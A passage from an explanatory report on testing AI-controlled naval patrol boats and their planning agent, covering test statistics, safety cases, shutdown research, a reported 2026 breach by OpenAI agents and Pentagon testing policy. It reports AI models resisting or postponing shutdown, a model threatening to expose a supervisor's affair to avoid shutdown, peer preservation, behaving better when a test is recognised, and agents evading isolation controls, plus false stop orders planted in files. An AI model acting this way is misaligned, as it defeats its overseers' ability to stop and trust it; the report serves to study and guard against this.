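If the squadron's agent plans 50 sets of taskings a day, 3,045 sessions would take 61 days, which is within the ninety-day window. But a 10 percent threshold is weak, because it still allows one session in ten to produce a new kind of failure, and in the coding data the chance was only about 15 percent when testing began. An automatic judge could label most sessions and cut the number people must check from 3,045 to 896, but the test would then need 8,943 sessions.

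The method also treats all failures as equal, so a clumsy patrol route and an order to ram a ferry would each count as one new kind of failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from failures too rare to detect if a single one can do unlimited damage.

For the boats, it seems best to combine a minimum of 90 days, a required set of test points and a sequential rule for the stop trials. Testers should write all three down before day 1, along with the point at which they will reject the boats.

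### What a safety argument adds

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems. The squadron's main claim might be that the boats are safe enough for unarmed daylight patrols of one bay. The smaller claims would be that the boats stay in the bay, that the switch stops them in time and that nobody else can command them.

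These claims need different kinds of evidence. The 3,000 presses support the claim about stopping but don't show whether the boats will stay in the bay. A tank holding only enough fuel for 40 kilometres is better evidence that they will stay than any number of clean patrols, because it limits a boat's range even if all the software fails. An engineer can also check every line of a small runtime monitor, which nobody can do with the AI's millions of learned settings.

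The argument can also use evidence from outside the ninety days. If another squadron had run the same version for 180 days without a failure in similar waters, an observer with no other opinion could add them to her 90. Her estimate of the chance of a year without a failure would rise from 20 percent to about 43 percent. A supplier's good reputation is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Under the simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use, five successes in five earlier projects give the next one a six in seven chance of success, provided it really is similar.

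Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all this evidence raises confidence only modestly and still can't support the extreme claims made in aviation. An alternative is to design the whole system so that its safety doesn't depend on such a claim about the software. They cite draft British nuclear guidance under which assessors never assumed a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, however good it seemed, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A commander who keeps her boats out of the ferry lane similarly reduces her reliance on the software, on a smaller scale.

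Writing the argument down also shows where more testing would be a waste. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that the trial waters resemble the real ones and, if they do, 95 percent sure that the failure rate is acceptable. Her overall confidence that the rate is acceptable should then be at least about 86 percent. Another year of testing in the same bay could never raise that minimum above 90 percent, whereas a week in the real patrol area might raise it further.

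Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they would now put much more emphasis on doubts of this kind. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the number of trials less often limited what testing could show. Engineers had to ask whether the test equipment was realistic and whether the program that marked each result right or wrong could be trusted. For example, if the sensor on a boat's gearbox sticks at "neutral", the testers will record thousands of successful stops whether or not the gearbox disengaged.

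A safety argument can still be worthless if the people writing it have already decided on the answer. The Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case completed the year before. The official review found that the people responsible had treated it largely as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of successful flying was safe. The commander should give her squadron's argument to an engineer whom the supplier doesn't pay, and ask that engineer to make the most convincing argument that the boats are unsafe.

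## Can testing show that an AI agent will let itself be switched off?

Testers can measure how often an AI agent obeys stop orders during the testing period, but they can't be sure from this that it will obey in service. Its response may depend on how the order is worded, where it comes from and whether the situation looks like a test. On the patrol boats, this is a much bigger problem for the planning agent than for the steering software.

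The boats' navigation and recognition software has no model of being stopped. It turns pictures and positions into labels and steering commands, and nothing in its input describes the switch or the people who hold it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes a similar point about the game-playing program MuZero. As far as anyone can tell, MuZero has no model of being shut down and couldn't prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on what people do.

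The steering software might still learn to avoid stops even if it has no concept of a stop. Suppose the supplier trains it by trial and error, and staff halt a boat whenever it gets close to a ferry. If a halted boat earns no further reward, the software may learn to behave differently wherever stops are common. It can't learn more once the supplier freezes it, so the commander only needs to ask how the supplier treated interrupted training runs.

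The planning agent, by contrast, reads messages, logs and orders, and one of them may mention that the commander will shut the agent down at noon. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says that it is easy to build a simple system that shuts down at the press of a button, but that difficulties begin when a system can consider alternatives, such as disabling the shutdown code or persuading people not to press the button.

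### The maths problems

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. Its researchers gave language models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

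*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the final version of the study, which covered 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of the runs in which nobody had told them to put the shutdown ahead of the maths.

Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

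The position of the shutdown instruction also mattered. Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, which the model receives before any user's message and which should carry more weight. But as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, the models were consistently more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction there.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained much of the result. In a similar test, they told three models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It didn't return when they also told the models that a newer model would replace them. When the shutdown order came only after the models had finished the problems, they always complied. A tendency to finish the task fits these results much better than a drive to survive does.

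An agent that keeps sending boats out to finish its plan can do as much damage as one that protects itself. The cause matters to the commander mainly because it affects the remedy, since clearer wording may cure the first kind of resistance. But even the 2 percent that remained in Grok 4 is 20 times the failure rate she allows.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from the experiment. It used a single task in which nothing serious was at stake, and once the researchers had told the models to comply, most of the remaining failures came from one model out of 13. These are good objections to predicting disaster from the maths problems. But the commander needs to know whether her own agent stops 999 times in 1,000, and neither side has results that show this.

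### Orders that an agent can verify

An agent may also ignore a stop order because it suspects the order is false. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting stop orders into recordings of programming work and observing how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the surrounding program to check the order's digital signature. The 63,000 tests combined seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings and ten points in each recording.

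The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of software tasks, 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks and for two smaller experiments without a signature check, one with genuine orders and one with false orders hidden in files or query results that the model read.

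| Model | Ignored a genuine order, check available | Ignored a genuine order, no check | Obeyed a false order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

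A good test record may prove little about how an agent will behave under other conditions. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost none of 3,000 genuine orders when there was a signature check, but ignored almost a quarter of the orders on the same 50 tasks without one. If the commander's testers sign every order, their results won't apply to an unsigned order that an officer later types in a hurry.

A model that readily obeys stop orders is also easy for an enemy to stop, unless it can check that the orders are genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine orders but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. The hostile test team should therefore include false stop orders among the instructions it hides in the planning agent's data. The squadron should also give the agent a way to verify orders, which its boats already have.

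Signing a shutdown order doesn't remove all resistance to it. In the developer sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after the program had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

When the models had no signature check, 77 percent of their failures involved carrying on working without refusing or asking for a delay. Testers who only count refusals would miss most of these failures, so they need to record what the agent does after it is ordered to stop.

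The wording of the stop order also affected whether the models obeyed it. In the developer sessions, they ignored "Stop now, please" in 2.7 percent of tests and a notice that the task had been cancelled in 0.3 percent. When a signature check was available, the cancellation notice had the lowest failure rate in all three sets of tasks. The squadron's stop order should probably state that the patrol plan is cancelled, and the testers should use that exact text.

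All of these tests examined only the model's response. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes an AI's decision to obey from whether the system and any subordinate agents have shut down. A planning agent could answer "terminated" while a copy it started earlier keeps sending taskings.

Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never giving the order. Anthropic reported such a case in 2025, in an experiment with fictional emails. Its model Claude read that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

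An agent may also protect other agents. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns from their training data or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the reason, the squadron shouldn't use one language model to shut down another.

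### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or hiding information. After the training, the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for the o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

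Suppose the squadron's planning agent recognises 90 percent of tests and always stops in those. In the other 10 percent, and in real service, it ignores 5 percent of stop orders. The testers would see a failure rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the rate in service. To show 99.9 percent reliability in service, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, instead of the 3,000 that would be enough if the agent recognised none. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. In practice, nobody knows what share it recognises.

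Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more obedient. In the DeepMind experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be a trick or part of the puzzle. A planning agent that mistook a real emergency for an exercise might similarly look for a clever way to continue.

Biyani and colleagues measured how artificial their tests looked by having two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The software and command-line tasks scored at least 0.92 on average, even before the stop order appeared. The developer sessions scored 0.43 before the order and 0.79 with it. Transcripts from real use scored about 0.81, so the developer sessions looked about as realistic even with the order included. However, the models under test may detect different clues than the two that made these estimates.

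The jump from 0.43 to 0.79 suggests that the stop exchange itself reveals the test to the agent, presumably because people rarely order an agent to stop in ordinary work. The commander can change this by making shutdowns routine. Her staff could shut the agent down for real twice a day, at random times and in the middle of its work, and do the planning by hand for an hour. Each shutdown would be both a test and a normal event. The staff should also keep the test plan off any server the agent can read.

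Real shutdowns take too long to provide much evidence within the window. The supplier freezes the agent on day 66, which leaves time for 50 shutdowns by day 90. If all 50 succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. But the squadron can continue the routine after it accepts the boats, and the evidence will accumulate as long as the version stays the same.

### The off-switch game

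Since behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, designers might instead build an agent that benefits from letting people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is possible. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass its human overseer, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the planning agent is considering a tasking that is worth +10 to the squadron with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent sends the tasking at once, the expected value is:

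0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it defers to an officer who knows which case is true, she approves the good tasking and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does better by leaving the switch alone, because the officer uses it only when the tasking would do harm.

This result depends heavily on the officer's judgment. If she is right with probability *p* in both cases, deferring is worth:

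10 × [0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*)] = 10*p* − 4

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if *p* is above 0.6. If the agent were 95 percent sure of its tasking, sending it would be worth 9, and the officer would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time for deferring to be worth more. With these payoffs, an agent that thinks its tasking is probably good gains from deferring only if it rates her judgment above its own.

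Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to its passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues likewise note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational. A planning agent with access to the crew response results could conclude that a tired watch officer is a poor judge.

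The game also assumes that the agent aims only to do what is good for people. If the supplier rewarded the agent for the number of taskings it sent, every tasking would be worth +10 to it and the switch could only reduce its score.

The human must also be the agent's only source of information about what people want. Suppose the officer is right 90 percent of the time, so that deferring is worth 5. An agent that could disable the switch, find the correct answer in a database and then decide would get 6.

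Designers can strengthen an agent's incentive to defer by making it less sure of its aims, but an agent that is too unsure becomes less useful. They also can't set this uncertainty directly in a language model, because training shapes the model's behaviour without giving it an explicit list of values and probabilities.

A model that understands its users well may do better by disobeying them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues in which a robot that acts on people's underlying preferences can outperform one that follows their literal orders. But the commander needs the agent to stop even when she is wrong, because she can't tell within 5 seconds whether she or the agent is right.

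### Why indifference is hard to design

Another idea is to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. Suppose finishing a patrol plan is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down on command is worth 8. The agent then gains 2 by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 12, it gains 2 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the right value changes whenever the plan does. An indifferent agent would also have no reason to repair a broken switch.

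Thornley proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents. An agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which it prefers. Agents that distinguish outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Patient agents will give up something they value now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will give up more.

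Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing would cause harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes might comply. In the Palisade experiment, GPT-5's rate of resisting shutdown fell to 0 percent, which supports him, but Grok 4's rate was 72 percent, so a request alone isn't always enough.

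Researchers have since trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which should remove the incentive to delay a shutdown. Thorstad points out that such an agent still chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even when the long run would let it achieve far more. A planning agent that chose this way might abandon half its patrol plans for no reason.

### The Hugging Face incident

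An agent's willingness to stop makes no difference if nobody knows that it needs stopping. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels and got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, so even a perfect kill switch would have been used too late. In the stopping chain, the chance that someone noticed in time was zero, which makes *q* zero as well.

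*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. The system under attack could cut off the agents' access without knowing who owned them. The squadron's tasking server should likewise be able to reject an agent that behaves strangely, without waiting for an explanation.

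CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The commander should therefore run the planning agent's alarms from day 1 of the window, even if they slow the tests.

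Outsiders can check only part of this account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the week when OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

### What an external switch secures

*The Law of Stop* notes that a model's written refusal to shut down has an effect only if the program around the model acts on it. The squadron's server can therefore cut off the planning agent's taskings whatever the model is disposed to do.

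This holds only if the agent has no other route to the boats and can't change the server's settings, restore its own access or hide a copy elsewhere. Testers can check these conditions much more directly than a model's dispositions. They could replace the language model with a simple program that has all its permissions, ignores every stop order, copies itself and sends taskings as fast as it can. If the switch cuts this program off within 5 seconds in 3,000 trials, the testers have good evidence about the switch, and it can't be distorted by a model recognizing that it is being tested.

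The simple program would try only the routes its programmers had thought of. The models in the Hugging Face incident exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, and a capable planning agent might find a vulnerability the testers had missed. The hostile test team should therefore attack the switch from the agent's own account, with help from a language model. The server should also run as little software as possible, to reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

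Shutdown tests on the model are still worth running because they can help the commander choose between suppliers. An agent that stops when asked can also save its work and report what it has already sent. But she should treat its cooperation as a convenience and base her 99.9 percent figure on the server.

Someone has to decide to press even a reliable external switch, and a planning agent that writes the squadron's status reports could influence that decision, deliberately or by mistake. If it wrongly reports that every boat is on course, the watch officer has no reason to press the switch. The officer's screen should therefore take each boat's position straight from its beacon, through a system that the agent can't write to.

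## When is the delay worth its cost?

The squadron's 20 boats protect nobody during their 90 days of testing. The commander has to weigh that loss against the harm untested boats might do. The Pentagon's leaders have mostly favored speed, and they have some good arguments.

### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants troops to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven priority projects, develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The squadron's planning agent is similar software.

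The strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to fielding, alongside contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". No statute sets the commander's 90 days, so the board could presumably waive them.

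Hegseth's best argument is that AI models age quickly. If a developer releases a better model every two months and the squadron needs 90 days to test each one, its planning agent will always be at least one version behind, while an enemy who skips the tests will have the newer one. Delay can also kill people. If the boats would have stopped an attack on day 40, the sailors who die in it die because of the testing rule, although no accident report will attribute their deaths to it.

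People who favour speed often point to Ukraine. Drone units there tell manufacturers what went wrong in combat, and manufacturers change radios and software within weeks because Russian jamming changes about as fast. A drone that spent 90 days in testing might reach the front with a radio the Russians had already learned to jam.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, American analysts tried to follow refugee movements with Project Maven, the Pentagon's image recognition programme. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven had been trained on images from Afghanistan and was not useful in Ukraine, so the programme needed new satellite images. Using the software exposed this weakness quickly, but an afternoon of testing on pictures of Ukraine would have done so too.

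Learning about faults through use works best when failures are frequent, obvious and cheap. A small drone that loses its signal fails in front of its operator and costs little to replace. But if a boat fails dangerously once in 600 boat-days, sailors need about as many boat-days as testers to discover the fault, and the failure happens while the boat is operating among real ferries.

On 28 September, Hegseth applied his reasoning about delay to counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must treat any delay in handling requests for these systems as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service can't repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates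 a new risk. Anyone who gets no answer within 30 days must notify Hegseth's office.

Officials must also record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrected copy is dated 5 November, and the reported corrections change only which lawyers handle the reviews.

The counter-drone memo is more careful than the January strategy. It lets officials grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, but only when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. Its ban on repeat reviews also makes sense, because a second service learns little by checking the same system for the same use. Its weakness is that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, so a busy one may find it easier to approve. The Pentagon could correct this by also requiring officials who approve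 a system to sign for its known risks.

### Did the January strategy remove human judgment?

According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the January strategy "apparently removed" Directive 3000.09's requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The strategy's public text doesn't support this reading, since it never mentions the directive or human judgment. Trump's June order to revise the directive also suggests that the directive was still in force.

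But Human Rights Watch has reason to worry, because Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy. The directive is policy rather than statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it. Outsiders also can't check the strategy's classified annex. On the public evidence, the requirement is still in force, but Hegseth has made it easier to remove.

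### The case for testing

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers to AI were long overdue for removal, which makes their criticism of the strategy more persuasive. They argue that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI much faster than its ability to evaluate it. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test facilities, staff or lawyers. The White House memorandum of June made assurance one of its four pillars but didn't assign it an office or any money. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating the priority projects.

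The speed of AI targeting makes small error rates matter more. In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. If 1 percent were wrong, officers would have had to catch about ten bad targets that day.

Language models can be wrong far more often than that on some tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025 on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models that can consult reliable documents would probably do better. The squadron needs to know how often its own agent reports a buoy or harbour entrance that doesn't exist, and no general benchmark measures that.

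Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed fielding defeats its own purpose. If nobody has found out when a model fails, its operators learn to distrust it and work around it. The Patriot crews had the opposite problem of trusting their software too much, but both problems come from not knowing when to rely on a machine. A crew that has watched the planning agent fail in fog during trials can ignore it in fog and use it on clear days.

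Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, extend just-war theory, which traditionally covers when and how a state may fight, to how states prepare for war. They argue that a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people but must test them rigorously before deployment, because deploying a weapon too early makes unjust killing and accidental escalation more likely.

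A state must also avoid frightening its rivals into fielding untested weapons. On this view, announcing a race can make everyone's weapons more dangerous, including those pointed at the country that announced it. Hegseth could reply that China will field such weapons whatever Washington says. That may be true, and it is a reason to field good weapons early, but the United States would still need to find out whether its weapons work.

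Regan and Davidovic accept that some risk of failure may be unavoidable, because testers can't anticipate every condition. If a system does fail, they want it to do so without causing harm. They also want testers to compare each AI system with the alternatives. For the squadron, the alternative might be a crewed patrol boat, which also has occasional collisions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to move some of the testing ahead of the contract award. A supplier would first have to show that its AI met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to provide a "model card" describing the training data and its gaps, the conditions tested, the known failures and the uses for which the system is not certified. The list of uncertified uses would be especially valuable to a commander setting an operating envelope, because suppliers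 rarely volunteer it.

The proposal's main argument is that a weapon gets harder to withdraw once it is in service, because companies and units come to depend on it. This is a real danger, but certification before the contract can't replace the squadron's window, because at that stage the boats may exist only as prototypes and the supplier hasn't met the crews who will use them. The cost of certification could also keep small companies from bidding.

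In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called on Congress to include robust guardrails in the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027.

### Fewer testers

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether the Pentagon's weapons work. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the department in getting the best systems to troops. The office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, and the order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

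Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do its work, according to CBS News. GAO lists 89 authorised civilian positions at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. In naval warfare, the area that matters most to our squadron, the number fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

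GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the office lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Its staff also worried that the services could use a fast-track buying route to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

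In August, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. In their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), they complained that the Pentagon had not justified the reorganisation by May 2026 and that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Terrill (2026) later covered the end of the public reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without these reports, a commander considering a new boat would find it harder to learn what testers thought of similar ones.

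Someone who wants AI in service quickly should want more testers, because cutting testers can delay fielding. Suppose the Navy has enough testers to run two 90-day trials at once, and the squadron is third in line. It will wait 90 days for its trial to start and another 90 to accept its boats, twice as long as the commander asked for. If the Navy keeps to the schedule by testing less thoroughly, she waits the full 90 days but gets less evidence.

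### A worked comparison

A former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief argues that AI safety and performance don't conflict, because the most accurate model is also the safest. That is largely right over a boat's whole life. But a boat that is still being tested on day 30 of the testing period can't guard a harbour, so the commander still has to choose between more testing and immediate protection.

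Let *L* be the harm that the boats would prevent per day if they were on patrol. Let *h*₀ be the expected harm per day from the failures of untested boats, and *h*₁ the expected harm after testing. If the Navy fields the boats at once, sailors will eventually find the same faults in service. Let *M* be the number of days after day 90 that this takes. Waiting is worthwhile if:

90 × *h*₀ + *M* × (*h*₀ − *h*₁) > 90 × *L*

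The left side is the harm that waiting avoids. It leaves out accidents during the trials, which should be rare on a closed range.

This example adds invented prices to the earlier figures. An unstopped failure costs $10 million on average and a stopped one costs $100,000. If crews stop 65 percent, the average failure costs about $3.6 million. With one failure every 30 days, *h*₀ is $120,000 a day. If testing halves this and sailors would take another 180 days to catch up, waiting saves $10.8 million during the window and another $10.8 million afterwards, or $240,000 for each day of delay.

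The boats' job is to guard a harbour. Suppose a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage and the boats halve its chance of success. The cost of having no boats then depends on how often an enemy attacks:

| Expected attacks | Cost per day without the boats | Better choice if the fleet has a dangerous failure every 30 days | The choice changes if failures happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 30 years | $46,000 | Wait | Less often than every 158 days |
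| One in 3 years | $456,000 | Field now | More often than every 16 days |
| One a month | $16.7 million | Field now | More often than every 10 hours |

In both the peacetime and wartime cases, whether to wait depends on how likely an attack is during the delay. The cost of waiting rises 365-fold from the top row to the bottom, and the commander's estimate of the failure rate is unlikely to be off by that much. Testing can't measure the likelihood of an attack, so she needs an intelligence estimate as well as a test report. At these prices, the break-even point is about one attack every six years.

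In the middle row, the right choice depends on the failure rate, which nobody knows before the trials. She should field the boats at once if they fail every 30 days, but wait if they fail every 15 days. To rule out a rate of one failure every 16 days at 95 percent confidence, she would need about 47 days without a failure.

In wartime, about 31 hours without a failure would be enough to rule out a rate of one failure every 10 hours. Those hours should include jamming. If jamming made failures 100 times as likely, as in an earlier example, and the enemy jammed the boats all day, the boats would fail about every seven hours, and she should keep them at the pier even in wartime.

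The result also depends on how quickly sailors find faults by using the boats. If they would have found every fault by day 90, waiting saves $120,000 a day and is worthwhile only if attacks come less than about once in 11 years. If the faults would stay hidden for another five years, waiting saves about $1.3 million a day and is worthwhile if attacks come less than about once a year. Crewed boats that could do half the work in the meantime would halve the cost of waiting.

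These sums count a sailor killed in an attack and a ferry passenger killed by a patrol boat as equal losses. But the Navy is responsible for the passenger's death, while the attacker is responsible for the sailor's, so the Navy might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of attack to avoid killing people with its own boats.

### Fielding in stages

The kill switch adds little to the delay, because it can be tested on a bench rig within days. Even in a war, the commander can insist on a tested kill switch while shortening the rest of the testing period. In peacetime, she can also let some boats start work before the others.

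If four boats begin patrolling the most important channel on day 36, after the stop trials, they might provide 40 percent of the whole squadron's protection. In the peacetime case, that protection is worth about $18,000 a day, while the boats' failures would cost about $24,000, so releasing only a few boats is not enough by itself to make early release worthwhile.

Tight limits on when, where and how the boats operate change the answer. If the boats patrol unarmed, by day and well away from the ferry lane, an unstopped failure might do 20 times as much harm as a stopped one, rather than 100 times. The four boats' failures would then cost about $5,000 a day. Even if the limits halved the protection the boats gave, the boats would still prevent more harm than they caused.

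Regan and Davidovic favour this kind of gradual deployment. They quote a 2021 comparison with medical residents, who take on riskier tasks without supervision as they gain experience. The planning agent could likewise start by only drafting taskings for an officer's signature and later send routine ones itself. Each step should depend on a written result. Otherwise, four accident-free boats will look like proof that all 20 are ready. By day 90 the four boats would have run for 220 boat-days, with only about a 31 percent chance of showing a failure that happens once in 600 boat-days.

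The counter-drone memo's time-limited approvals are useful for early patrols because they expire unless someone renews them, so a supplier that is slow to finish the tests loses its patrols. But a unit that has come to rely on the boats will press for renewal. The commander should allow one renewal at most, and only if the supplier has completed named tests during the first approval.

The commander also needs written conditions for withdrawing the boats. With four boats, two dangerous failures in 30 days would be a sensible limit, since at the expected failure rate the boats would reach it in less than 2 percent of 30-day periods. But even if the true rate were four times as high, they would reach it in only about 19 percent of periods, so she should also withdraw them after any missed stop, or any dangerous failure that the watch officer didn't notice. She should make withdrawal automatic,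 so that nobody has to argue for it while the fleet is short of boats.

Auditors at GAO recommended similar steps in December 2025, urging the Pentagon to involve testers in planning, test in repeated rounds and get continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. By August it had addressed none of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

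Congress may add a source of warnings about commercial AI models already in use. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Companies would have to disclose their security practices and past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would also report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it material.

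The bill would probably cover the developer of the planning agent's model but not the company that sells the boats. The bill would help the Pentagon learn about faults that appear on other customers' systems, which the squadron's own tests can't reveal. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, and someone would still have to pass them on to the squadron.

An agent that plans 50 sets of taskings a day could also send 350 in the seven days before the company had to report anything. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the attack began, so a report under the seven-day rule could have arrived on day 16. The squadron should keep the clause in its own contract that requires warnings within hours.
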